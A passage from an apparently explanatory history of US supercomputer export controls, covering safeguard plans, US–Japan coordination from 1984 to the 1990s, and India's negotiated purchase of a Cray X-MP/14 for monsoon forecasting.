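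In development mode, a user whose project had passed an initial check could freely write, edit and test programs, but with limits on the computer's resources. These limits were essential because without them a user could have run a full-scale weapons calculation under the guise of testing. In production mode, a program could use the computer's full power, but the security personnel and the exporter's representatives first had to certify that it matched the approved use. Software and physical protections then kept anyone from altering the certified version, and any change needed fresh approval.

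The computer kept a detailed log of all use and a separate log of security events. For every production job, the operating system also recorded how the program had run, so that staff could build a statistical profile of it. The rule did not specify which characteristics to record, but processor time, memory use and the amount of data read and written would be obvious choices. A weather model that covers the same region every morning does roughly the same amount of work each time, so staff could investigate a run that took three times as long as usual or produced no forecast.

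A profile could show that a program had changed but not what it was calculating. If someone had certified a weapons program under a false description, its profile would still have been consistent, so the profiles were useful only if the original certification was sound.

### Terminals, networks and incoming data

A safeguard plan generally required the buyer to get authorisation before connecting the supercomputer to any computer outside the centre or putting a terminal outside the facility. In the 1980s many scientists used supercomputers through terminals in another building or city.

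If the licence allowed remote terminals, they needed physical security equivalent to the centre's own and could use only a minimal share of the computer's resources. Each terminal connected through a dedicated line and a network access controller, a device between the terminal and the supercomputer. Security personnel checked the user's password and identity before granting access. Data from outside the compound had to pass through a separate processor or a network access controller first, so that staff could examine it. Weather centres dealt with this requirement daily because their observations came from outside.

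American centres had resisted some of this themselves. In August 1985 the working group proposed voluntary guidelines for supercomputers at American universities and companies, including physical security for all remote terminals. According to the State Department papers, the National Science Foundation, which was about to fund four new university centres, said this was impracticable because there were too many terminals. It suggested better security in the "front-end" computers that handled traffic to the supercomputer. The committee accepted the other guidelines and told the working group to reconsider the one on terminals. The 1996 list for foreign buyers included both terminal and front-end security.

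### Maintenance and spare parts

The exporter carried out all maintenance. It kept as few spare parts on site as possible, in an area only its representatives could enter, and they had to account for every part.

These conditions let the United States enforce the others. It could not take back a computer from a foreign university, but it could let the machine break down. After a violation, the bureau could suspend or end the licence, stop the delivery of spare parts and refuse licences for more parts. The buyer could not maintain the machine itself, because it had no Cray-trained engineers of its own and could not reach its small stock of parts.

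The list also required the exporter to set up a separate electronic link to the computer for remote monitoring if the American government asked for one. Only the exporter's staff could use the link, and they could use it to diagnose faults, inspect work in progress, audit completed work, and collect the logs and statistical profiles. Remote monitoring could supplement or replace the representatives on site.

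### Committees

The plan could require three management bodies, including a Steering Committee and a Security Staff. The Steering Committee, made up of nationals of the importing country, oversaw the computer's management and operation. The buyer or its government selected the Security Staff, which made sure that the safeguards were in place. It is unclear from the rule whether the Security Staff were the same people as the security personnel on site.

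The Technical Consultative Committee had experts from the importing country and the exporting company. It was the only one of the three bodies that had to include at least one of the exporter's employees. It approved every account, kept the list of users and advised the other two bodies.

Buyers also needed a peer review group if they were "multiple-purpose" users, such as universities, where chemists, engineers and meteorologists might share the computer. The group had an expert from each authorised department or field. It reviewed requests, recommended which projects and users to accept, and set how much computing each project should need.

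### Reports, audits and inspections

Under a plan with all the conditions, several groups checked the centre's work at different intervals:

| Interval | Who checked | What they checked |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Security personnel | Usage logs |
| Monthly | Security personnel and exporter's representatives | Use of the computer and operation of the safeguards, in a written report |
| Monthly | Peer review group | Runs that exceeded a project's limits |
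| Quarterly | Independent consultant | Use of the computer and operation of the safeguards |
| Yearly | Security Staff | Physical security, procedures and technical controls |
| At least yearly, on short notice | US government or exporter's officials | Programs, data, logs and users |

The buyer paid for the independent consultant, but the export control authorities of both countries had to approve the choice. A rule proposed in the Federal Register (May 1995) defined the consultant as a non-government firm in the importing country with experience of auditing computer systems. Neither the buyer nor its government could own or control the firm, since the government itself might be involved in misusing the computer. Still, a local firm that depended on government contracts for its other business might hesitate to accuse a state laboratory.

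American officials inspected the computer every year. They could read users' source code, examine input and output data, compare the logs with the licence, and check that every user was acceptable. A user who heard that inspectors were coming could delete an incriminating program, so the inspectors also examined files that the security personnel had sampled at random and stored securely. Between inspections, the buyer had to cooperate with inquiries and hand over the logs on request. The logs had to show at least who had used the computer, when and for how long, and the name and purpose of each project.

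The Bureau of Export Administration estimated that each usage or authorisation log would take an average of five minutes and each monthly report half an hour. One usage log a day would therefore take about 30 hours a year, and the monthly reports another 6. These estimates covered only the paperwork, not the round-the-clock supervision, the exporter's on-site staff or the consultant.

Officials did not expect to detect all misuse. The 1985 papers record broad agreement that users from hostile countries were unlikely to do military or intelligence work on an American supercomputer if they had reason to think someone would monitor it. The working group thought they were more likely to take the risk if the work was important, no less powerful machine could do it, and the chance of detection was low. By this reasoning, a log could still deter some users even if nobody had time to study it properly,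 as long as those users did not know this.

### A weather program's path through the safeguards

Suppose a university in a tier 3 country buys a supercomputer under a licence with all 36 conditions, and one of its meteorologists wants to run a new forecasting model. She first describes the project and its purpose. The peer review group then decides whether the project is acceptable and estimates how much computing it should need. A national weather service with only one approved use would have no such group, so her request would go straight to the next stage.

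The group sends its recommendation to the Security Staff and the Technical Consultative Committee. The committee must approve the applicant's account, so at least one of the exporter's employees can object. The security personnel check that she is an acceptable user and not a restricted national. If she wants more processor time than the licence allows in a month, the centre has to ask Washington. Then the security personnel open her account and give her a password while a representative of the exporter watches.

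She writes the model in development mode and tests it on a small region or a short forecast, within her limits. Her weather observations come in from stations around the country through the separate processor. The security personnel may look at her program at any time during this work, or stop a test and read the output.

When a model was ready, the security personnel and the exporter's representatives had to certify it, but the rule did not specify how. A forecasting model can have many thousands of lines of code, and a Cray engineer would know the machine far better than the physics of the atmosphere. Another meteorologist would be the best person to notice that a supposed weather model did not forecast the weather. The peer review group would include one, but probably from the same university and perhaps the same department.

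The certified model can now use the full power of the computer. If the meteorologist finds a mistake a week later, she can correct the certified version only after the security personnel approve the change, with guidance from the exporter's representatives. Each run adds to the model's statistical profile, and the peer review group reports any run that exceeds the project's limits. Months later, an American inspector may open a stored sample of her files and ask what a particular subroutine does.

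These procedures would slow down an honest scientist and force a dishonest one to get past several people in succession, though most of those people would be compatriots and some would be friends. We can't tell from the plan alone whether the monitoring of real computers was strict enough to prevent misuse.

### Which buyers faced which conditions

No buyer automatically had to meet every condition on the list. Under the 1996 rule, most customers for machines below the tier limits needed no individual licence and so had no plan. However, nationals of tier 4 countries still could not use a computer shipped under the new general licence for machines above 2,000 Mtops.

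Computers usually qualified for a reduced set of safeguards if they were used only for financial services, insurance, reservations, point-of-sale systems, marketing mailing lists, or stock control for shops and wholesalers. The rule did not list the reduced safeguards, but it did allow restricted nationals to use such a system as long as they could not program it. A Cuban traveller, for example, could type a booking into an airline's reservation system but could not write new software for the airline's computer.

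The May 1995 proposal in the Federal Register had a more formal arrangement, with three grades of safeguards.

| Grade | Countries | Safeguards | Certificate from buyer's government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum conditions | Ten allies, including Britain, France, Germany and Australia | Secure shipment, no transfer without permission, no access for restricted nationals | Not required |
| Level 1 | Nine countries, including Austria, Sweden, Singapore, South Korea and Mexico | A plan with nine points, including passwords, checks on entry and monitoring of use | Required from 1,950 Mtops |
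| Level 2 | Countries of greater concern, including Taiwan, Poland, Egypt and India | A plan with safeguards from a list of 34 | Always required |

A Level 1 buyer had to monitor the computer "appropriately" but could decide how. A Level 2 buyer might have to accept the exporter's staff, certified programs and foreign inspectors. Under the proposal, a Level 2 computer with a single purpose, such as oil exploration, would generally need fewer safeguards than one with many. If the United States made an exception for a country to which it would normally refuse a supercomputer, it would require suitable safeguards from the Level 2 list.

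### The history of the list

The first 34 conditions on the 1996 list are nearly identical to those on the Level 2 list from May 1995, except that "computer" replaces "supercomputer". The bureau added two conditions, which covered the exporter's remote link to the computer and the obligation to provide staff for a fixed period.

The bureau also narrowed the definition of "restricted nationals". In the 1995 proposal, the term included people from Level 2 countries who were involved in nuclear weapons, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, or certain other forbidden activities, which would have covered weapons scientists in the buyer's own country. In 1996 it covered only nationals of the seven tier 4 countries. The change removed the explicit ban on those scientists, although weapons work was still not an approved use of a civilian computer.

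Before 1996, the rules on supercomputers were in a separate section of the regulations, section 776.11. The Bureau of Export Administration's 1995 proposal, *Export Administration Regulation; Simplification of Export Administration Regulations*, says in its preamble that the new part on licensing policy would bring together large portions of the old parts, including the one that contained section 776.11. The 34 conditions were therefore probably a revision of safeguards already in force. A small error in both the 1995 and the 1996 lists supports this. The condition on the peer review group refers to number 28 for the Security Staff and the Technical Consultative Committee, but those bodies are under number 30. They may have been number 28 in an older version, until someone inserted two conditions above them and forgot to correct the reference.

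When the Bureau of Export Administration raised the threshold in February 1994, it promised another rule that would revise the safeguards for certain countries once talks with Japan had finished.

The different grades of treatment went back at least to the three thresholds Commerce proposed in January 1990. In June 1991 a White House statement in the Public Papers of the Presidents (1991) required strict safeguards for countries that posed a security or proliferation concern, such as those outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Commerce Department Relaxes Computer Export Rules* (1992), a White House fact sheet from April of that year, also groups together the ten allies in the 1995 proposal. Until then, every supercomputer export had needed its own licence unless it went to Canada or Japan. The new rules allowed approved exporters to ship supercomputers to approved customers in the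 ten countries without a review of each sale.

The best evidence for the 1980s is the State Department papers of August 1985, which show that in 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to include a clause in all foreign supercomputer sales denying access to nationals of countries under the COCOM embargo. The clause covered Chinese nationals, although officials expected to reconsider China's status. By 1996 Chinese and Russian scientists were no longer restricted nationals.

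The papers also contain a draft policy for supercomputers that the American government owned or controlled. It had six measures:

- security at the computer centre against theft or unauthorised use
- checks to limit entry to authorised persons
- passwords or identity codes for all users
- no passwords for visitors from embargoed countries
- no "conscious or direct ties" to those countries' networks
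- appropriate monitoring of use

All six reappear in the Level 1 plan of 1995, several almost word for word, and the phrase about "conscious or direct ties" was still in the 1996 list. The 1985 draft did not apply to exports, but it was meant to give American centres rules equivalent to those already applied to foreign buyers, so the export conditions of the time were probably similar.

The more elaborate conditions are harder to date. The 1985 papers discuss screening foreign users' programs, which resembles the later certification of programs. The separate development and production modes, the statistical profiles, the quarterly consultant and the three-body management structure all appear in the general list of May 1995. Some may have been in individual plans years earlier, since officials and manufacturers negotiated those case by case. India's plan for its Cray X-MP/14, for example,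 had its own terms. The practice of requiring a plan has lasted much longer than the list, and in August 2026 the regulations, in a copy on CustomsMobile, still had a security safeguard plan requirement for computers.

Few plans from the 1980s are public, partly because the early arrangement was secret. According to a footnote in the 1985 papers, the existence of the agreement with Japan and West Germany was not generally known, and officials were to treat it as classified.

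## How did the United States and Japan coordinate their controls?

American law did not bind Fujitsu, Hitachi or NEC, and COCOM's veto did not apply to sales to countries such as India. If the United States alone had refused a sale, Cray would have lost the order and the buyer could still have bought a supercomputer from Japan.

A Toshiba subsidiary broke COCOM's rules by selling the Soviet Union machine tools for shaping submarine propellers. A speaker in *U.S. Export Policy and National Security*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, said the United States had no direct way to control a company like Toshiba before it made such a sale.

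Washington also could not put much pressure on the Japanese makers through their supply of parts, because the American makers bought their chips from Japan. FCCSET expected this dependence to worsen if Fujitsu took over Fairchild Semiconductor, an important alternative source of logic chips for Cray.

Without an agreement, the United States and Japan would have had trouble maintaining safeguards even where both were willing to sell. A safeguard plan cost the buyer money and took away some of its independence, so a manufacturer could have won orders by asking for fewer guards or no foreign inspectors. Common conditions removed that advantage as long as both governments enforced them.

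Visiting scientists were also a problem, because a Soviet scientist could use a supercomputer without owning one. By August 1985, 44 of the 109 American-made supercomputers outside the Defense Department were in foreign countries, according to the State Department papers from that month. American officials thought it futile to keep Soviet bloc scientists away from some supercomputers if they could run military programs on others, and Japanese machines would soon add to the number.

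### The 1984 arrangement

On 16 March 1984 a senior interagency committee in Washington decided to seek an agreement with Japan, which the State Department papers describe as the only other manufacturer of supercomputers. Japan agreed to the clause that barred nationals of embargoed countries from using exported machines.

Johnston calls the result the "Supercomputer Safeguard Plan" and writes that it covered exports to every country except the United States, Japan and Canada. It therefore applied to sales to Britain and France as well as India. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the controls also prohibited sales to organisations known to be developing weapons and to known terrorist entities.

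The United States ran the arrangement informally, without published regulations, and Japan set up a similar system. According to the National Academies, Japanese law let the government restrict exports of strategic goods on the basis of COCOM, the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Australia Group (which deals with chemical and biological weapons) and similar arrangements. That list does not include the understanding with Washington, so Japanese officials probably relied on their existing power to license computers on the COCOM list, whatever the destination.

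Secrecy suited both governments because neither had to explain to a friendly country why that country could not have the same terms as Canada. But it later caused trouble, because a Cray salesman who suspected that NEC had offered a buyer easier conditions could not check which conditions NEC was supposed to require.

Documents of the time suggest that the controls were first aimed at the countries under the COCOM embargo, although McLoughlin and Fergusson describe the arrangement as the first multilateral attempt to control supercomputers explicitly for non-proliferation purposes. The State Department papers give three goals for the American restrictions on foreign sales: to keep embargoed countries from acquiring a supercomputer, learning how to produce one, or using a Western one for military or intelligence work that a lesser machine could not do. The papers mention nuclear weapons design,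 but not the possibility of India or Israel building a bomb. Non-proliferation probably became the main purpose only towards the end of the decade. The same safeguards could serve both purposes, which may be why later writers did not distinguish between them.

Later accounts of the arrangement leave out West Germany, which was not yet a manufacturer.

### The ground rules of November 1986

India's first order tested the arrangement. India wanted at least two supercomputers to forecast the monsoon. Its talks with Washington about safeguards had been deadlocked for about a year, and it had meanwhile shown interest in a Japanese model. In November 1986 the United States and Japan agreed on ground rules for competing over the sale, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. By late December, Washington was complaining that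 Japan was not following them.

The newspaper did not report the terms or what the Japanese had allegedly done. To make the competition equal, the rules would have had to cover the model as well as the safeguards. The Indians wanted the latest models and had no interest in the older ones that some American officials were more willing to sell, so a Japanese company could have gained an advantage just by offering a newer machine under the same conditions.

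McLoughlin and Fergusson write that the two governments modified the 1984 agreement in 1986, and they may mean these ground rules. The Japanese did not win the order. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reports that India received permission in October 1987 to buy a Cray X-MP/14. The prospect of a Japanese sale may still have helped India negotiate with Washington, since American officials knew that if they demanded too much, they might lose both the sale and any say over how India used the machine.

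### The June 1991 accord

By late 1990 the arrangement needed changing. Goodman and colleagues report that American manufacturers were pressing for easier terms as relations with the Soviet Union improved. New machines were making the list of named models out of date. Several European companies, which the arrangement did not bind, also seemed ready to start making supercomputers.

In November 1990 President Bush called for better multilateral controls on high-performance computers. American and Japanese officials negotiated from March 1991 and finished on 6 June. The White House (1991) announced the terms the next day. Besides the 195 Mtops threshold, there were four main ones:

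- Exports to many "free-world trading partners" would go through simpler procedures.
- Countries of concern, such as those outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would have to accept strict safeguards, and some applications might fail altogether.
- The two governments would consult each other before every supercomputer export to such a country.
- They would seek the cooperation of several European countries with emerging suppliers.

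Commerce also promised to publish the procedures and safeguards, so American exporters could at last read the rules that applied to them.

Goodman and colleagues add that each country had 30 days to review the other's licence applications. If NEC applied to sell a supercomputer to India, for example, Washington would learn of it before Tokyo issued the licence and have a month to object. The White House spoke only of consultation, so an objection was probably not a veto like the one COCOM members had. The review still made undercutting harder, because neither government could quietly approve a sale that the other had refused. It also gave each government commercially sensitive information about planned sales by the other country's manufacturers.

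In May 1992 Commerce published five levels of treatment for supercomputer exports. Sales between the United States and Japan, the two "supplier states", carried no controls. Commerce would generally refuse licences for restricted countries such as Iran, and any sale it did allow them would have required every safeguard. The three levels in between closely resembled the grades of the 1995 proposal, with minimal requirements for allies such as Britain and France.

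France had not yet joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty when this rule came out, but it was still counted among the trusted allies, so officials did not treat treaty membership as a strict test. They were worried about countries such as India, Israel and Pakistan, which were outside the treaty and might be building weapons in secret, whereas France's weapons were public knowledge.

American exporters seemed pleased at first. The accord freed some smaller machines, such as the Cray XMS, from the controls and set some thresholds higher than Commerce had originally proposed.

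The approach to the Europeans was much less successful. The United States and Japan were still the only supplier states in the 1992 rule, and the arrangement was still bilateral when American officials reviewed it in early 1995. European members of COCOM had to follow its rules on sales to the Soviet bloc and China until March 1994, but no European government appears to have accepted the supercomputer accord's wider duty to consult before selling to a country like India.

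A separate dispute over how Japanese public bodies bought supercomputers led Japan to promise in June 1990 that bidding would be open and competitive. The promise appears in letters published as USTR's *Japan Supercomputer Procurement Agreement (1990)*.

### Did Japan enforce the rules more loosely?

Johnston reports that American manufacturers complained that lax enforcement let Japanese companies sell in markets closed to Americans. Goodman and colleagues also report that the manufacturers thought Japanese producers were not held to similar standards. Neither account of the complaint includes an example of a sale. The manufacturers also wanted looser controls at home, and the complaint was a useful argument for them.

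The US complaint of December 1986 deserves more weight, because American officials knew the terms that Japan had supposedly broken. But they also wanted Cray or Control Data to win the order, and accusing Japan of breaking the terms was one way to put pressure on a competitor.

*Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* argues more broadly that American allies controlled exports less tightly. It reports that Japan's trade ministry had about a twentieth as many licensing staff as the United States and handled about a twentieth as many licences. Japan evidently required licences for far fewer goods, but if both figures are right, each Japanese official had about as many applications to examine as an American one. Supercomputers were a tiny part of the total, and even a small office could have examined a few sales a year carefully. The Toshiba affair is stronger evidence of weak Japanese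 enforcement, though it concerned machine tools, which were much more common than supercomputers and easier to misdescribe.

The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group that campaigned for strict controls, made the opposite claim. *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers* (1995), the English version of its article for the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun, asserts that Japan, the only other serious producer, had export controls as strict as America's. The article gives no evidence for this. The claim suited the group, just as the opposite claim suited the manufacturers, because the group wanted to show that American companies were not losing sales to less scrupulous foreigners and so did not need looser rules.

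American officials had less to gain by reporting Japanese strictness, so their evidence for it is better. In August 1985 William Schneider told his interagency committee that the Japanese had been particularly vigorous in enforcing safeguards at home. They had already refused three dozen visa applications to keep nationals of embargoed countries away from supercomputers. The United States had no equivalent policy, and when Japanese negotiators asked about this, the Americans said the matter was under review. According to the State Department papers, the partnership with Japan and West Germany would be difficult to maintain unless Washington at least barred such visitors from US government supercomputers.

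The GAO also looked at foreign competition for its 1998 report, and foreign officials told it that Japan's controls were similar to American ones. Officials can be expected to speak well of their own controls, but American manufacturers also reported that they had not lost sales to foreign competitors in tier 3 countries, the group that included China, India and Israel. They had good reason to report any such losses.

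The two claims mostly concern different periods. The manufacturers complained when the terms were still secret, and they may have been right about those years, though there is little evidence. By the mid-1990s, the Wisconsin Project's claim was closer to the truth.

### The fight over a higher threshold

After 1991 the Americans instead began to press Japan to loosen its controls. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the Clinton administration unilaterally announced a threshold of 2,000 Mtops in September 1993, and Japan protested before agreeing to 1,500. Goodman and colleagues describe the 2,000 figure as a proposal that American negotiators took to Japan in October. Both accounts can be true if the Japanese objected because the number was announced publicly before anyone had negotiated it with them.

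Japan's resistance seems to conflict with the view that it cared less than the United States about controls, but Japan may have had a commercial motive. Odessey (1995), in *Relaxation of Export Controls on Computers Will Go Ahead*, reported for the US Information Agency that American industry officials were complaining that Japan was stalling on a further increase in the threshold to protect its manufacturers from more competitive American ones. Although the threshold was the same for both countries, keeping it low would have hurt American companies more if they had more machines to sell just above it.

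In early 1995 an interagency group under the National Security Council ordered a study of whether the arrangement with Japan was working, so that any changes would be ready for talks later that year. The Stanford study by Goodman and colleagues was part of this effort. By summer the Pentagon wanted to allow computers of up to 7,000 Mtops to be exported to many more countries without a security plan.

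In July the State Department sent the other agencies a memo proposing to end the accord unless Japan agreed to an "acceptable" control level. The Wisconsin Project obtained a copy and quoted from it in Yomiuri Shimbun. The department wrote that the government should "seriously consider whether a continuation of this control regime is warranted" if the new threshold was so high that the United States had a near monopoly of the market.

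The Wisconsin Project presented this as a threat to make Japan give way. The sentence it quoted can also be read as a practical point, that an agreement was useful only if both countries sold the controlled computers. If nearly every computer above the new threshold was American, there would be few Japanese sales left to coordinate, and Washington would be giving Tokyo a say over American exports for little in return. The Wisconsin Project also stated that Japanese supercomputers competed only with the slowest American models, which supports this reading. The State Department may have intended both the threat and the practical point.

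A Japanese delegation came to Washington in early August, before the Americans had settled their position. One American official said that the visitors "were told to stay tuned". President Clinton announced the new policy on 6 October. In *Between a Rock and a Hard-Drive*, Arquilla (1996), who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, pointed out that the 1984 agreement required Japan's assent. He wrote that the Japanese government had provided no input before the announcement and had still not approved the policy.

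On 4 December William Reinsch, the under secretary of Commerce responsible for export controls, told reporters that the discussions had been "successfully concluded" and that there would be no formal announcement of an agreement. According to Odessey, officials declined to say whether Japan had accepted the American policy in a rewritten agreement or the two sides had resolved the matter another way. Commerce published its tier system the following month.

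### What became of the accord

The United States did not carry out the State Department's proposal. According to the Georgia Institute of Technology's catalogue, the Stanford study by Goodman and colleagues was much of the basis for "a renegotiated bilateral treaty with Japan", so the two governments probably revised their agreement. The arrangement had been informal from the start, so "treaty" is a strong word for it.

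The accord was still in use several years later. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) refers to American efforts to obtain cooperation "consistent with the HPC Agreement" and to particularly close work with Japan. By then, much of the accord's work had passed to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a larger body that replaced COCOM in 1996 and covered conventional arms and dual-use goods, including computers.

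Wassenaar included Russia and the European suppliers that Washington had hoped to recruit in 1991, but on weaker terms. The United States had favoured consultation before shipments during the negotiations. Under the final arrangement, as McLoughlin and Fergusson describe it, members reported sensitive sales twice a year and refusals within 60 days. No member could block another's sale, so if one country refused a buyer, another could still sell it the same computer. The United States and Japan had set out to prevent this in 1984.

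Japan kept some safeguards of its own, including pledges that foreign buyers of powerful computers had to sign. Among other things, the buyer promised not to increase the computer's performance without the exporter's permission. Japan's trade ministry, now called METI, issued a notice on these pledges in December 2000. A later amendment, set out in METI's *輸出貿易管理令別表第１の８の項に掲げる電子計算機等の輸出許可申請に係る誓約書について（お知らせ）の一部を改正する通達新旧対照表*, raised the threshold for a pledge from 0.75 to 1.5 weighted teraflops. The lower figure matched the American threshold of April 2006, probably because both governments followed Wassenaar's list.

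## How did India buy a Cray X-MP/14, and on what conditions?

India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the summer monsoon, on which most farming in the subcontinent depends. Murtugudde (2019), in *Predicting weather is hard*, dates Indian interest in computer forecasting to the 1970s, when harvests were growing but a drought could still ruin them. A panel of experts recommended setting up a centre to forecast the weather three to ten days ahead for farmers, and buying the computers it needed. With that much notice, farmers could delay sowing or harvest early.

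### Gandhi's request

Over tea at the Waldorf Astoria hotel in New York in 1985, Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi asked President Reagan for a supercomputer for monsoon forecasting, and Reagan agreed. The National Security Council and other agencies then tried to talk Reagan out of it. Jagadish Shukla, an Indian-born meteorologist then at the University of Maryland, tells the story in his memoir, *A Billion Butterflies*. *Truth bombs about climate change* (Modi, 2025), a review of the memoir, retells it.

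ThePrint's *Indian-born scientist wrote to Obama on fossil fuel lobby*, an account of a discussion of the book in Delhi, dates the request to 1987. That is too late, because by December 1986 the two governments had been deadlocked over safeguards for a year. India may have asked even before the tea in New York, because Reuters reported in March 1987 that India had been trying to buy a supercomputer for more than two years.

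Gandhi and Reagan also signed a memorandum on the transfer of advanced technology in 1985. Indian officials treated the computer as a test of whether Washington was serious about the memorandum. In a letter of October 1987, Gandhi told Reagan that the computer and the Light Combat Aircraft, a fighter that India was developing with American help, had "acquired a special symbolic status" (National Security Archive, 1987).

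### The dispute over safeguards

The State Department wanted the sale in order to improve relations with India. Since Gandhi's first visit to Washington in 1985, the United States had promoted trade and investment, hoping to get past its political differences with Delhi. The Christian Science Monitor reported that American officials expected US business investment in India, then $500 million, to grow by 30% the following year. A refusal would have come at a bad time, because an American proposal to sell radar aircraft to Pakistan had just soured relations again.

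Other officials feared that the technology would end up in the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier, whatever India promised. They also suspected that India would use the computer for defence, possibly against Pakistan, America's main ally in South Asia. Another worry was that a supercomputer could produce programs that made slower computers run faster, and that an outsider who studied those programs might learn something about the supercomputer's design.

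The standard clause in the State Department papers already addressed part of this by barring nationals of embargoed countries, such as a Soviet scientist in Delhi, from using the machine. But the Americans still had to decide whether they trusted India to enforce the clause, and how they would know if it did not.

Sources close to the talks told Reuters that most of the American opposition came from defence officials. Indians blamed Pentagon hard-liners who opposed closer ties in general. This explanation was probably too simple, because the Defense Department was meanwhile working out which technologies it could release for the Light Combat Aircraft. The department could release some aircraft components and withhold others, but a supercomputer was a general-purpose machine whose owner could choose what to calculate once it was running.

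Early US proposals therefore included American operators for the computer and surprise inspections. Operators would see the jobs being run each day, and surprise inspections would give a dishonest user no time to delete files. India objected that both infringed its sovereignty. The computer would belong to an Indian government centre in the capital, but foreigners would decide when it ran and could enter without notice. India did not object to safeguards as such, and kept negotiating them for a year.

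In early December 1986 the negotiators reached a tentative agreement in New Delhi. They kept the terms secret, but The Christian Science Monitor reported a widespread belief that the United States no longer insisted on either demand. People close to the negotiations expected this concession to meet tough opposition in Washington. According to Reuters' sources, both delegations had conceded more than their instructions allowed and then adjourned to consult their governments.

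Gandhi also had critics at home. Some doubted that India needed the machine, and others disliked the whole plan to modernise the country with imported Western technology.

### Reagan's acceptance

Gandhi wrote to Reagan on 7 January 1987. Reagan replied on 13 March, and the American ambassador, John Gunther Dean, delivered the letter by hand on 25 March. In the copy held by the National Security Archive, Reagan reminded Gandhi that the United States had made the sale "contingent on an appropriate safeguards agreement". American officials had reviewed the package that negotiators initialled in December, and Reagan accepted it as a satisfactory basis for exporting a supercomputer to India.

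Reagan listed the computer first among the technical favours in his letter. He also wrote that an American company had offered to launch an Indian satellite well before the earliest possible space shuttle flight, and that the Defense Department had finished reviewing technologies for the Light Combat Aircraft. Shukla said in Delhi that he had been told India had to buy the computer to get other technology agreements done, and the letter supports this.

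The passage on the computer in Reagan's letter does not mention nuclear weapons. He raised proliferation near the end, mostly in connection with Pakistan, and urged Gandhi to consider Pakistani proposals for joint action. ThePrint concludes from declassified CIA files that Washington mainly wanted to keep its technology away from the Soviet Union, and that fear of Indian nuclear research was only the "ostensible" reason for the conditions. But American officials had named nuclear weapons design among the computer's dangers in December 1986, and Reuters did so again in March 1987. The Americans probably had both fears, and the Soviet one was easier to raise with Gandhi because it did not involve accusing India of building a bomb.

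### The refusal of the X-MP/24

Reagan's letter did not name a model. On 27 March, two days after Dean delivered it, The New York Times reported that Washington would allow only a less powerful machine than India had sought. An Indian official told Reuters that if the report was true, the Americans "have not been sensitive to Indian concerns". The American embassy replied that India would get a powerful supercomputer "relevant to its needs".

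India had asked for a Cray X-MP/24, but Washington considered it too advanced to release and offered the X-MP/14 instead. The first digit in these names is the number of processors and the second is the memory in millions of words, so the X-MP/14 had the same amount of memory but one fewer processor. Reuters relayed a description of the American offer as "generations inferior" to what India wanted, which was wrong if it referred to the X-MP/14. Rajya Sabha's *Written Answers to Questions* (1987) records that the minister of state K. Natwar Singh told India's upper house of parliament in November that the two models used identical processors and exactly the same technology.

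The refusal slowed India's calculations but hardly limited which ones it could do. Any program that fitted into the memory of an X-MP/24 would also fit into that of an X-MP/14. A program that made full use of the X-MP/24's two processors would take at most twice as long on the smaller machine, so a weapons designer would have had to wait until the next day for some results. The longer running time did make monitoring easier, because a large unauthorised job would have taken up more of the computer's time and been harder to hide.

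Forecasters also lost less than Indian officials had suggested. Halving the distance between grid points in a weather model takes about eight times as much work, because the model has four times as many points on the map and needs twice as many time steps. Doubling the computer's speed therefore allows a grid only about a quarter finer. Indian officials had insisted in the spring that monsoon forecasting needed the more powerful computer, but in November Natwar Singh said that the X-MP/14 met India's needs. Although he had a purchase to defend by then, the arithmetic supports his claim more than the earlier one.

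India did not accept the smaller machine until October, days before Gandhi's next visit to Washington. The Los Angeles Times called the delay an embarrassing stalemate.

### From signature to delivery

On 9 October 1987, Dean and the Indian foreign secretary, K. P. S. Menon, signed two agreements in New Delhi. One covered the sale of the X-MP/14, and the other set guidelines for future American computer exports to India. Until then, Cray had sold this model only to Western allies and to the Arabian-American Oil Company. India was the first Third World country cleared to buy it.

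The guidelines mattered to India because it saw the X-MP/14 as a first step. In his October letter, Gandhi told Reagan that India was going ahead with the purchase and hoped the model would "be upgraded quickly to fully meet our requirements". At the White House on 20 October, the two men agreed to consult regularly. Reagan (1987), in *Remarks Following Discussions With Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi of India*, said the consultations would ensure that supercomputer exports to India kept up with scientific advances "while at the same time safeguarding U.S. technology". From this, Gandhi could expect better machines and the Pentagon continued controls. The two governments later failed to agree on a second Cray, for an institute in Bangalore.

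That day Gandhi also gave an assurance that India did not have or want nuclear weapons and had no intention of producing them "unless constrained to do so". An official who already distrusted India would have noticed that qualification.

The agreements gave India permission to buy the computer, but it still had to negotiate a contract with Cray. On 5 May 1988, the Department of Science and Technology signed the purchase contract with Cray Research and a separate agreement for system software and hardware maintenance. K. R. Narayanan, a minister of state whose responsibilities included science, atomic energy and space, reported this to parliament that August (Rajya Sabha, *Written Answers to Questions*, 1988).

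The buyer was the National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting (NCMRWF), which the government set up in 1988. According to a history of its computers, NCMRWF dedicated the X-MP/14 to the nation on 25 March 1989, exactly two years after Dean delivered Reagan's letter. Gandhi performed the ceremony. It was India's first supercomputer, but the design was not new. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993), a Washington Post article about the Bangalore sale, described the related Cray model in that deal as 11-year-old technology, which would date the design to about 1982.

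At the discussion in Delhi, Montek Singh Ahluwalia, a former deputy head of India's Planning Commission, said he thought two things had helped to persuade the Americans: the model's age and Gandhi's decision to start building an Indian supercomputer, the future PARAM. The second is doubtful as a reason for the first American decision, because the negotiators initialled their safeguards package in December 1986, and UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industrial development, dates the Indian programme to 1987. UNIDO also names delays in getting the Cray as the programme's main motive. The programme could still have influenced the final terms in October, when Washington had more reason to settle.

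### What conditions applied in New Delhi?

Neither government appears to have published the safeguards agreement. Indian ministers' answers to parliament covered the model and the contract but not the security arrangements, and Reagan's letter described the December package only in general terms. This account of the conditions therefore relies on press reports and on Shukla, who helped set up the computer. George Mason University's *Curriculum Vitae of Jagadish Shukla* states that he helped establish the Delhi centre in 1989 at Gandhi's request.

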